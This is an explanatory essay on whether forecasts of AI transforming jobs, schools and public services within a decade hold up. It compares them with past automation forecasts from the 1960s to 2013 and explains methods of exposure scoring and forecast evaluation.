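# Forecasts that AI will transform work, education and public services within ten years, and how past technology forecasts fared

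## The claim that AI will transform work, schools and public services in ten years

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that once required human intelligence, such as drafting a report, marking an essay or reading a scan. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, company leaders, banks, governments and some economists have forecast that AI will profoundly change jobs, schools and public services within about a decade. Earlier forecasters expected automation to empty offices and factories, film to take over the classroom, and computer systems to cut the cost of health care. Most of the dates they gave have passed, so comparing what each one actually predicted with what happened can help in judging today's forecasts.

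### Gates's claim, and its strong and weak forms

The best-known recent version comes from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. In February 2025 he told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that intelligence is rare today ("a great doctor, a great teacher") but that over the next decade AI would make it "free, commonplace". His examples, in the transcript accompanying Grabien's *Bill Gates*, were great medical advice and great tutoring. He thought this would solve the shortage of doctors and mental health professionals, and asked whether people should then work two or three days a week. He said humans would not be needed "for most things", though NBC DFW's *Bill Gates* notes that he made an exception for activities like baseball, which people would rather watch other people play. At Harvard that month, he also predicted that "free intelligence" would soon ease shortages in medicine and teaching,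 according to the Harvard Gazette's *Even Bill Gates thinks AI is a little scary* (2025).

So the claim covers work, schools and health care, which is a public service in many countries. Gates later added government offices. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, reports Gates's view that AI can streamline applications for student aid, health insurance and food assistance, and make government more efficient.

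The strong form of the claim is that by about 2035 AI will do most of what doctors, teachers and office workers now do, and employers will need far fewer people. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, holds a similar view. In a 2023 book quoted by NBC DFW, he wrote that AI tools will make workers more efficient for a while but "are fundamentally labor replacing". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear.

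The weak form of the claim is that AI will change many of the tasks in most jobs, while the number of jobs could rise or fall. Academic economists seem closer to this view. In May 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of US economists whether ten years of AI use would substantially raise unemployment rates in advanced countries. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that, weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than a tenth agreed. But more than half expected AI to hurt the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and nearly 70% expected it to make the returns to education much less certain.

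Gates has moved between the two forms of the claim. In August 2025 he said that higher productivity can create more jobs and free up people's time for smaller classes or longer holidays (Coacci, 2025, in Fortune). In his annual letter of January 2026, reproduced in Pringle's *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full* (2026), he called the effects on the job market "hard to model" and expected them to grow over five years. By August 2026 he was telling The New York Times that mass job losses were inevitable unless governments acted (*Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His essay that month, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), called for a plan to ensure that the good outweighs the bad. Throughout these eighteen months he still expected large benefits in medicine and teaching, but his forecast for employment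 changed.

Gates knows the industry from the inside. He left Microsoft's board in 2020 and says profit no longer drives him, although his foundation spends money on AI for schools and clinics. Luu, who has reviewed the records of several well-known futurists, judged that Gates and the other early Microsoft leaders had an uncannily accurate vision of the future but dated their predictions too vaguely for anyone to score. The same caution applies to the ten-year claim.

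### Capability, adoption and effect

The claim is vague partly because it conflates three kinds of forecast. Software that reads X-rays can illustrate all three.

A capability forecast is about what a technology will be able to do by a given date: "By 2030, software will find lung tumours on chest X-rays as reliably as an experienced radiologist." Researchers can test that by giving the same images to the software and the radiologist. An adoption forecast is about how many people or organisations will use the technology: "By 2032, half of American hospitals will have bought the software and use it every day." An effect forecast is about how that use will affect jobs, learning, costs or output: "By 2035, hospitals will employ a fifth fewer radiologists."

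Even if scan-reading software works, hospitals may not buy it because they lack the money, because it will not connect to their record systems, or because the law still requires a doctor's signature. Hospitals that do buy it may still need as many radiologists, since doctors may order more scans if each one costs less to read. Gates makes the same point about programming in his January 2026 letter. He writes that AI makes software developers at least twice as efficient, but that cheaper code also raises demand for code, much as cheaper computing once enlarged the market for computers.

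Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks it 80% likely that the software will match a radiologist, 60% likely that most hospitals will adopt it if it does, and 50% likely that radiologist numbers will fall if they adopt it. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. The forecaster can be quite confident about the technology and should still consider the job losses unlikely, at least by this route.

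The distinction also determines whether people later judge a forecast correct. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which scored several hundred old predictions, gives flying cars as an example. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, since engineers had built some by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by that date did not.

Gates's sentence combines forecasts of capability ("great" medical advice), adoption ("free, commonplace") and effect (an end to the doctor shortage). He is more careful in his later letter, writing of always-available medical advice that "We aren't quite there yet." He says developers still have to make the systems reliable and connect them to doctors and nurses who can check and overrule them. Better models would help with reliability, but connecting the systems to staff is largely a matter of reorganising clinics.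 Gates expects governments to lead that work because he does not think the market alone will.

### What forecasters go on

Forecasters use four main kinds of evidence. Capability trends are the scores of successive AI systems on the same tests, which forecasters extend into the future. Exposure scores are task-by-task ratings of how much of each job AI could do or speed up. Trials compare people who use an AI tool with similar people who do not. Employment data, from official surveys and company payrolls, track how many people work in each occupation and what they earn.

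None of these kinds of evidence covers every step from what AI can do to its effects. Test scores are good evidence of what software can do, but not of what hospitals will buy. Employment data come closest to the effects people care about, but they arrive late and mix AI's effects with everything else that moves the job market. For example, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that jobs exposed to AI were already getting worse before late 2022, so ChatGPT could not have caused that earlier decline.

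### Exposure, displacement and unemployment

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) provides the standard measure. It counts a task as exposed if access to a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model applied this rule to a US government database of 19,265 tasks. From their ratings, the paper estimates that around 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected.

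These figures depend heavily on which capabilities and software the raters counted. When the human raters considered only the language and coding abilities that models already had, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed. When they also included other generative models and future software, the figure rose to as much as 49%.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) sets out the arithmetic behind this. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system can deliver the speed-up by itself, 0 if it cannot, and ½ if the speed-up would need extra software, deeper integration with the employer's systems or the ability to interpret images. A job's exposure is the sum of its task scores, each weighted by the task's share of working time. For example, a clerk might spend 50% of the week writing letters (score 1), 30% matching invoices inside the company's own system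 (score ½) and 20% at the front desk (score 0). The clerk's exposure would be 0.5 + 0.15 + 0, or 65%. But the ½ is a convention, and the clerk's exposure would be 50% if invoice matching scored 0 and 80% if it scored 1. Mouchel and colleagues found that this choice determines whether their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 benchmark, and they argue that no data can settle it.

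Mouchel and colleagues matched usage data to their tasks and found measurable use of Anthropic's model Claude in only 7.6% of them. That understates the use of AI in general, since people may do the other tasks with a rival product, but it gives an idea of the gap between what AI could do and what people use it for.

Displacement is the loss of a worker's present job to a technology, whether or not the worker finds another. High exposure may or may not lead to it. An employer whose clerks finish their letters in half the time can dismiss some of them, or keep them all and answer more letters. The researchers who build exposure scores mostly acknowledge this. Eloundou and colleagues do not predict when anyone will adopt the technology, and their measure does not distinguish helping workers from replacing them. Mouchel and colleagues write that exposure "is not displacement, realized adoption,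 or a forecast of wages". *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) adds that the same score can mean different things for two people in the same occupation, because AI may cover all of a junior employee's typically narrow set of tasks, while an experienced colleague has other work to turn to. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) likewise cautions against using exposure measures to predict specific economic consequences.

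There is even a data set in which the relation runs the "wrong" way. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) compares nine broad occupation groups across countries and finds that employment grew faster in the more exposed groups. I would not read that as proof that AI creates jobs, since

 exposed jobs are largely clerical and professional ones that may have been growing for other reasons, and the same data show exposed groups doing relatively worse when the paper's hiring index was high. But it does rule out treating an exposure score as a count of lost jobs.

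Job displacement and unemployment are different measures. The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job, so displaced workers raise it only while they are still looking. In a hypothetical town of 1,600 adults, 1,000 are working or looking for work and 40 of those are unemployed, a rate of 4%. AI then displaces 60 workers, of whom 30 find other jobs, 15 keep looking and 15 give up or retire early. The town now has 55 unemployed out of 985, a rate of 5.6%. Displacement affected 6% of the workforce, but the unemployment rate rose by 1.6 percentage points. The 15 who stopped looking appear only in the labour force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, which falls from 62.5% to 61.6%. Unemployment can also rise without displacement if firms dismiss nobody but stop hiring school-leavers.

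Much of the disagreement over jobs is about how many people will end up in each of those groups. Gates accepts that past technologies created more jobs than they eliminated, but he expects AI to be different because it will spread across the whole economy at once, leaving little room for one industry to hire the workers another has laid off. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) reports that he does not think retraining will be enough. If retraining does prove to be enough, the unemployment rate could stay roughly where it was even after very large displacement.

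### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, one needs a date, an outcome that somebody measures, and a tolerance, meaning how far off the forecast may be and still count as correct. Many forecasts lack a measurable outcome. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, by the US grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives good and bad examples. A 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 cannot be scored, despite its clear dates, because the forecasters did not say how accurate a weather forecast had to be to count as reliable.

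Mullins allowed a tolerance of 30% of a forecast's horizon (the time between making the forecast and the date it names) on either side of that date. The study built on *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013). A forecast made in 2025 for 2035 has a ten-year horizon and a three-year tolerance, so it counts as correct if the event happens between 2032 and 2038. It counts as wrong if the event happens earlier, such as in 2029. A twenty-year forecast has a tolerance of six years either way.

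Mullins acknowledges that the 30% tolerance is a judgement. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 8% of the time under a 10% tolerance, 21% under the 30% tolerance, and 33% under a 50% tolerance. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance used.

A forecast's wording also affects whether it counts as correct. Mullins allows a margin of error around a single named year, but none beyond a range such as "within ten years". Gates's "over the next decade" would then run from 2025 to 2035, and free, commonplace tutoring that arrived in 2037 would count as a miss, though it would have passed if he had named 2035. The study reads "soon" as one to five years and "substantial" as more than 30%, and it doesn't count statements that something "may" or "could" happen as forecasts. Under those definitions, the "substantial increase" in unemployment that the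 Clark Center asked about would be a rise from 4% to above 5.2%. It is impossible to know whether the economists had anything like that in mind.

A 2025 forecast that "AI will transform education" has no date, and "transform" could mean anything from pupils using chatbots for homework to schools without teachers. An enthusiast could declare it true already, while a sceptic could deny it forever. By contrast, a forecast made the same year that "unemployment will reach 10% by 2030" can be checked against official statistics once the forecaster names a country. Allowing a timing error of 30% of the five years gives a window from the middle of 2028 to the middle of 2031. If the rate peaks at 9.5%, the forecast fails, but readers can see how close it came.

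Gates's claim can be reworded in the same way, as an adoption forecast that a survey could test: "In 2035, at least half of American secondary-school pupils will use a free AI tutor every week." A forecaster could also give it a probability, which Open Philanthropy found long-range forecasters rarely do. Readers need probabilities to judge a forecaster's record, because being right half the time is a good result for forecasts made with 50% confidence but shows overconfidence if the forecaster claimed 90%.

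Claims about cause are harder to test. A recession could push unemployment to 10% in 2030 without any effect from AI, and a forecaster who had predicted that AI would cause it would still be right about the number. Mullins did not score forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen", reasoning that nobody can verify them. Almost every forecast about AI and jobs has that form, so checking one requires both the number and separate evidence of what caused it.

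## Forecasts of mass unemployment from automation and microchips, 1960 to 1990

Forecasters made similar claims about computers in the 1960s and about microchips in the 1970s. Four of the best-known forecasts came from an American economist, a committee of American intellectuals, two British trade union officials, and two economists using a large model of the US economy. The committee and the union officials expected mass unemployment, while the others considered much the same machines and expected most people to keep working.

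### Simon's forecasts about machines and about jobs

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, predicted in the 1960s that machines would "within twenty years" be capable of "doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord dates the sentence to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, while *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to a 1960 book. He certainly held the view by 1960, when the editors of a business-school volume asked him whether machines would one day manage the corporation. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes his answer that machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function of an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years".

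This capability forecast failed. Even if counted from 1965 and extended by Mullins's tolerance, the forecast period ended in 1991, when no machine could clean a hotel room or chair a meeting. Simon was also too early in expecting computers to match human problem-solving within a decade, though he rightly thought that eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace. Langlois notes that in a 1994 interview Simon counted all his predictions as fulfilled except the one about a computer beating the world chess champion, which he thought was off by only a factor of four.

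His employment forecast was separate. Predicting that machines will be able to think and decide, he wrote, "says nothing of how we shall use them". For that he relied on comparative advantage, the principle that a task should go to whoever is *relatively* best at it. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. A firm gains more by putting its computers on the arithmetic, so it will employ fewer bookkeepers per thousand staff and more stenographers, even though the computer beats both. (The ratios were invented to explain the principle, which is just as well, since stenographers later dwindled too.)

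Simon predicted that people would still have jobs in 1985, but that more of them would maintain machines, design products and organisations, or deal with other people. Langlois thinks this part of the essay holds up remarkably well. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted about 66 million Americans in work in 1960 and 107 million in 1985. The unemployment rate was higher in 1985, at 7.2% compared with 5.5% in 1960, but the country was still recovering from a deep recession, and there had been no general loss of work.

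Another writer in The New York Review of Books reported that Simon called himself a technological radical but an economic conservative. His technological forecast failed, which left his economic one untested. He had argued that people would keep working even after machines could do everything, and machines had not reached that point by 1985. Comparative advantage also determines only who does which task, not whether the tasks left to people will pay enough to live on.

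### The Triple Revolution and the 1966 commission

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a much darker memorandum. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the writer Michael Harrington. The committee expected "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, to produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. It argued that most people could buy goods only because they had a job, so displaced workers would buy less, firms would sell less, and more people would lose their jobs. The committee wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, and to fund public works and train an extra 100,000 teachers a year during the transition.

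The signatories thought no responsible observer would try to state the exact pace of the change, so the memorandum gives no unemployment figure for a specific date. It does make narrower claims that readers can check against official data.

The committee's most striking claim was that private firms had almost stopped creating jobs. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962, and it foresaw no significant private job creation if automation spread through services as many expected. Commentary's *Automation and the State*, by one of the signatories, shows how the figure could be so low. It attributes 46% of the growth to direct government employment, 19% to government purchases, 16% to non-profit institutions and 14% to private part-time jobs, which leaves about 5%. A new welding job at a private shipyard with a navy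 contract would not have counted as a private-sector gain. By the BLS's ordinary definition, private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969.

The committee also pointed to a falling labour force participation rate, and argued that official figures understated unemployment because they left out discouraged workers. It estimated that over eight million people wanted work, twice the official count. This was a good point about measurement but a poor forecast, since participation rose from about 59% in 1964 to 67% in 2000 because many more women took paid jobs. Men's participation fell from 83% in 1960 to 75% in 2000. The committee also did not expect Black unemployment to drop substantially, but the official rate for non-white workers fell from 10.8% in 1963 to 6.4% in 1969, which was still about twice the white rate.

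The White House replied that Johnson had asked Congress for a commission on technology and the economy. This became the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, which reported in 1966. According to Zeman (1979), in *The Impacts of Computer/Communications on Employment in Canada*, the commission concluded that automation was not dramatically different from earlier technical change, and that governments could prevent unemployment by using tax, spending and interest-rate policy to keep demand growing. Zeman thought its work "very political". Its members included the heads of IBM and of the car workers' union, and it did its research at a high point of American optimism. But it presented far more statistics than its opponents had, and Zeman blames it for ending serious American discussion of the subject for over a decade.

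The commission was right about the next few years. The committee had calculated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year to stop unemployment rising, and by a further $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. That arithmetic was reasonable, but the committee was wrong to think that demand could not grow so fast. Output grew by around $47 billion in 1964, and by more in each of the next two years, and unemployment averaged 3.8% in 1966. In a letter to The New York Review of Books that May, Simon cited the low rate as evidence that "economic institutions, not technology" determine the level of employment. These years did not fully test the committee's forecast, because it had warned that military spending was propping up employment and might shrink, and the Vietnam War increased that spending instead.

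### The British microchip alarm

On 31 March 1978 the BBC science series Horizon broadcast *Now the Chips are Down* (Goldwyn, 1978). The programme showed a driverless tractor, a computer-run warehouse and a word processor that let secretaries build letters from standard paragraphs, and traced all of them to the microprocessor, a computer on a single chip. In its listing for the programme, the BBC warned that higher productivity would "cost millions of jobs". It gave no date for the losses, so nobody can score the forecast. The economist Duncan Weldon observed in Chicago Booth Review in 2026 that the same description would fit AI with very minor changes.

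Barrie Sherman, research director of the white-collar union ASTMS, took part in the programme's studio debate. A year later he and Clive Jenkins, the union's general secretary, published *The Collapse of Work*. According to Zeman's summary, they predicted that British unemployment would rise from 1.5 million to 5 million by 1990. However, a passage Zeman quotes from the book puts the date at the end of the century, and a union paper cited in Harman's *Is a Machine After Your Job?* puts it in the mid-1990s.

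The forecast was wrong whichever of these dates is used. Official surveys put British unemployment at about 2 million in 1990, about 3 million in 1993 and 1.6 million in 2000. It peaked at about 3.3 million, nearly 12% of the labour force, in 1984.

Jenkins and Sherman also forecast the number of employees in each industry. They expected the total to fall from 22.4 million in 1978 to 21.3 million in 1983 and 17.1 million in 2003. The 1983 forecast was close to the actual number of about 21 million, but by 2003 Britain had about 25 million employees. They underestimated the decline of manufacturing. Their forecasts for manufacturing industries add up to 4.5 million workers in 2003, and the actual number was nearer 3.5 million. Their total was too low because they underestimated employment in services. For example, they expected insurance, banking and finance to shrink from 1.1 million employees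 to 650,000, but banks and insurers alone still employed about a million.

The accurate figure for 1983 is not good evidence that the forecasters understood the cause. Britain had gone through a severe recession in 1980 and 1981, when high interest rates and a strong pound hurt exporters. Few factories had yet reorganised around microprocessors, and reorganising around electric motors had earlier taken decades. A 1978 University of Warwick study was similarly accurate. Zeman reports that it predicted 10% unemployment by 1982, and the rate that year was slightly higher.

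Other forecasters predicted totals close to Jenkins and Sherman's 5 million without assuming any effect from microchips. Their book cites the Cambridge Economic Policy Group, which forecast 4.5 million unemployed by 1990 because it expected growth to slow to zero. It also cites a Sussex forecast of 2.5 million if the economy grew by 3% a year and 4.8 million if it grew by 2.5%. Half a percentage point of growth therefore made about as much difference as microelectronics was supposed to make. Jenkins and Sherman thought Britain would have more unemployment if it rejected the technology, up to 5.5 million, than if it embraced it, presumably because of foreign competition. Their 5 million was a forecast of total unemployment in an economy that used chips, and they did not attribute all of it to the chips.

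Many people disputed these forecasts at the time. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, warned in 1979 that most of the gloomy predictions projected past trends forward, which made little sense if technology was about to break those trends. The government's policy advisers thought estimates of three to five million unemployed overlooked new markets. Computer Weekly's *Cashing in on the Chips* (1979) called the threat to jobs a "non-problem" compared with the difficulty of moving people from one job to another, and warned that the new jobs might go to Germany and Japan.

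Tom Stonier, a professor at Bradford, made one of the most extreme-sounding forecasts, and it proved fairly accurate. According to Zeman's overview, he predicted that within thirty years no more than 10% of the population would have jobs in the present sense. But in the excerpt from his own paper, Stonier expected 10% of the labour force to be enough to produce everyone's *material* needs, such as food, clothes and appliances, and he wanted a much larger education system to employ others. By 2009 farming and manufacturing employed roughly a tenth of British workers, though Britain imported many of its goods.

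### Leontief and Duchin's model

American interest revived in the early 1980s. *The future of work* (1982), an article in the BLS's journal, reported that the use of robots in manufacturing had nearly quadrupled in two years and that most analysts expected sales to climb faster still. Growth from such a small base is little guide to total employment. Leontief and Duchin tried to calculate total employment in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), using the input-output method for which Wassily Leontief had won a Nobel Prize.

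The method starts with two tables. One lists what each industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar's worth of output, and the other lists how many workers of each occupation it needs to do so. The modellers then change the entries to reflect new machines. An insurer with word processors, for instance, needs fewer typists per dollar of insurance but buys more computers. The modellers also specify what households, governments and foreign customers will want to buy in each future year. The model then calculates how much every industry must produce to meet that demand, including the computers that insurers need and the chips that computer makers need. Multiplying each industry's output by its labour requirements gives the number of workers needed in each occupation, year by year to 2000.

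In symbols, if A is the table of purchases between industries, L the table of labour requirements and y the list of final demands, then the basic calculation is:

workers = L(I − A)⁻¹y

The term (I − A)⁻¹ adds up the whole chain of suppliers. (I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1.)

An invented example shows how employment can rise despite automation. Customers buy $100 million of insurance, and each million requires five clerks and one programmer, or 600 workers in total. New machines cut the clerks to three per million, but the insurer now buys $10 million of computers, whose makers need four workers per million. That makes 300 clerks, 100 programmers and 40 computer workers, a total of 440. If demand for insurance then rises by 40%, the total becomes 616, slightly more than at the start, although there are 80 fewer clerks.

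Leontief and Faye Duchin estimated that by 2000 the American economy would need over 20 million fewer workers, or about 12% fewer, than it would need to make the same goods with the old technology. They expected clerical workers to fall from nearly 18% of all workers in 1978 to about 11%. The 20 million was a saving relative to a much larger future workforce, not a forecast of unemployment. They did not expect automation to cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, provided the changeover went smoothly.

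In 2000 the BLS counted 137 million people in work and an unemployment rate of 4.0%. Clerical and administrative support workers made up about 14% of those employed. The model was therefore right that office work would decline, but it predicted too fast a decline. Its broad conclusion about unemployment was correct. Its main weakness was that it assumed the same final demand with and without the new machines. If automation makes insurance cheaper, people may buy more insurance or spend the savings on something else, and the model could not include either effect.

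### The occupations that shrank

The pessimists were often right about particular jobs. A report for a British government board, cited by Harman, listed 29 occupations at risk, including proofreaders, draughtsmen, secretaries, filing clerks and warehousemen. The forecasts were most clearly right about typing. The number of American secretaries, stenographers and typists fell from nearly 5 million in 1983 to a little over 3 million in 2000, while total employment grew by more than a third. Almost all of these workers were women. The TUC had warned that job losses would fall on women in Britain, where they often made up 70% of clerical staff.

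Some factory workers had already lost their jobs before the alarm began. An ASTMS paper that Zeman excerpts reports that the cash register maker NCR cut its manufacturing workforce from 37,000 in 1970 to 18,000 in 1975, because electronic machines took about a quarter as much labour to make as earlier models. Japan's main colour television makers went from about 48,000 workers in 1972 to 26,000 in 1976 while producing 25% more sets.

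National unemployment rates leave out much of what happened to such people. In Britain, the number claiming long-term sickness benefits rose from under a million in 1979 to more than two million by 2000, with high concentrations in former mining and manufacturing districts. Many of these claimants would probably have had jobs in a stronger local economy, but the unemployment figures exclude most of them. Other displaced workers found lower-paid jobs. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), the forecasters of the 1960s knew that factory workers were getting hurt, but mostly thought a well-run country could manage this.

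### Demand and new occupations

An industry sheds workers when its productivity grows faster than its sales. Japanese television makers more than doubled their output per worker in four years while production rose only 25%, so employment fell. Zeman describes case studies of banks and insurers from a 1979 French conference, in which researchers had expected to find job losses from computers. They found that employment had grown between the mid-1960s and mid-1970s, at about half the rate of the volume of services. Computers had made staff more productive, but demand had grown faster than productivity.

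For the economy as a whole, the question is whether people will keep finding things to buy. The economist Robert Heilbroner, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, doubted it. Simon expected average family income to reach $28,000 in 1966 dollars soon after 2000. *Automation Anxiety* (Technology Job Is No Excuse, 2013) recounts Heilbroner's reply that demand must hit a ceiling if incomes kept doubling. Simon answered that he greatly respected people's ability to think up ways to spend money. He was right about spending, but average family income in 2006 was only a little over $12,000 in 1966 dollars, less than half his forecast.

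Much of the spending supported new kinds of jobs. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, notes that farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000. He argues that automation raises the value of tasks that machines cannot do, an effect people miss when they look only at lost jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, add that new occupations have repeatedly restored the demand for labour. For example, factories and offices created many new kinds of work while American farms were rapidly mechanising.

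New occupations are much harder to forecast than job losses. A union researcher in 1979 could go through a list of existing jobs and estimate how many typists a word processor would replace, but the list did not include web designers. Even the new jobs that people did foresee seemed too few to make up for the losses. Harman cites Horizon's estimate that a fully computerised Britain would have 60,000 software engineers and similar staff, which he reasonably thought was far too few. By the early 2000s Britain had several times that number.

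The new jobs often went to people other than those who had lost the old ones. Apricitas' *The Interpersonal Economy* reports that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 in work rose from about 62% in 1960 to about 82% in 2000. It attributes most of the growth in services to people joining the labour force, many of them women, rather than to workers moving from factories.

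## The 2013 estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk

Worries about automation returned after the 2008 financial crisis, when unemployment stayed high for years and Google announced that it had built driverless cars. In 2013, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. President Obama's economic advisers and the Bank of England adopted their method, according to the New Statesman, and one of the designers of Finland's basic income trial cited the study.

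Like the British union researchers of 1979, Frey and Osborne went through existing jobs and asked which ones a machine could do. They judged only 70 occupations themselves, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702, which covered about 97% of American employment.

### From 70 labels to 702 occupations

The labelling drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers read job descriptions and task lists from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. They gave a job a 1 if they thought the best available equipment could do *all* of its tasks, assuming enough data existed, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about and gave 37 of them a 1, including cashiers, dishwashers, taxi drivers and accountants. Surgeons, lawyers, clergy and waiters got a 0.

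Next, Frey and Osborne identified three "engineering bottlenecks" that stop machines from doing a job. O*NET has no rating for how easily a machine could do a job, so they used nine of its ratings to represent the bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | O*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perceiving and handling objects | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
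| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

The model represents each occupation, such as waiter, only by these nine ratings, most of which describe the level of ability the job requires. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb rates low, packing oranges into crates quickly rates medium, and performing open-heart surgery rates high.

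To turn the nine numbers into a probability, Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier. It helps to picture each occupation as a point on a map that has nine dimensions instead of two, so that jobs needing similar abilities lie close together. The classifier gives every point a score, f, on the assumption that neighbouring points have similar scores. How similar depends on the distance d between them:

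similarity = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. Two jobs a distance ℓ apart have a similarity of 0.61, but at 3ℓ it is only 0.01, so the label of one is almost no guide to the other. An unlabelled job therefore takes its score mainly from the labelled jobs around it, and a job with no labelled neighbours gets a score near zero. A second formula converts the score into a probability:

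p = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, while 2.75 gives 94% and −2.75 gives 6%. (The full calculation also averages over the uncertainty in f.) In a simpler model, a given increase in originality would always change the score by the same amount. In the Gaussian process, the effect of originality can depend on other traits of the job. For example, originality could matter only in jobs that involve little manual work.

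Waiters came out at 94%, although the experts had labelled them 0. This was possible because Frey and Osborne treated the hand labels as fallible, so the model's estimate could differ from a label that did not fit those of similar jobs. Waiters presumably scored much like cashiers and casino dealers on the nine scales, and those jobs were labelled 1 and ended up at 97% and 96%. The model used only those nine scores, whereas the experts had read what waiters do and doubted that a machine could do all of it.

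Finally, they classed occupations scoring 70% or more as high-risk, set the cut-off between low and medium risk at 30%, and counted the workers in each group. This put 47% of workers at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The United States had about 2.2 million waiters in 2010, so classing waiters as high-risk added roughly one and a half percentage points to the 47% figure. Maids and housekeeping cleaners, at 69%, just missed the high-risk group.

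The estimate depends heavily on the threshold used. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, recalculated it with employment data that left out the self-employed and got 48% at the original threshold. The share at risk rose to 64% with a threshold of 50% and fell to 31% with one of 90%.

Frey and Osborne tested their model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and checking its predictions on the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. For a random pair of occupations, one labelled 1 by the experts and the other 0, the model ranked the first higher about 89% of the time. The experts' labels were therefore consistent with the nine ratings, but the test cannot show whether the experts were right about what machines could do.

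Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, doubted that the labels were accurate. Accountants, for example, were labelled 1, meaning automatable, even though O*NET lists interviewing staff, interpreting a company's results and designing the systems that produce them among their tasks. The experts were also told to assume that the data existed, although gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. And people who build machine-learning systems may tend to overrate what those systems can do.

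### What the paper said about timing

The paper is vaguer about dates than most citations of it. Frey and Osborne described the high-risk occupations as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". In a section on limitations, they wrote that "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They explained that employers might find workers cheaper than machines, and that regulators or public opposition might slow automation.

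The 47% figure was therefore a forecast of technical capability and did not predict adoption or job losses. Mullins's rule about "may" and "could" would probably have excluded it from scoring. On a generous reading, its forecast period ends between 2023 and 2033.

The individual probabilities have no date either. Frey and Osborne defined them as the chance that an occupation is truly computerisable, which nobody can confirm until someone has computerised it. If restaurants still employ waiters in 2050, a defender of the 94% estimate for waiters can say that the job will be automated later.

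They were less careful elsewhere in the paper. They suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-scoring occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They expected a first wave of automation to replace most transport and logistics workers, office support staff and factory workers. A reader could reasonably expect enormous job losses from this.

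In a New Statesman interview seven years after publication, Frey was concerned that people had misunderstood the study by treating jobs at risk as jobs that would be automated. He still called the study "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

### The OECD's much lower estimate

The best-known reply came from researchers working for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, with national figures ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

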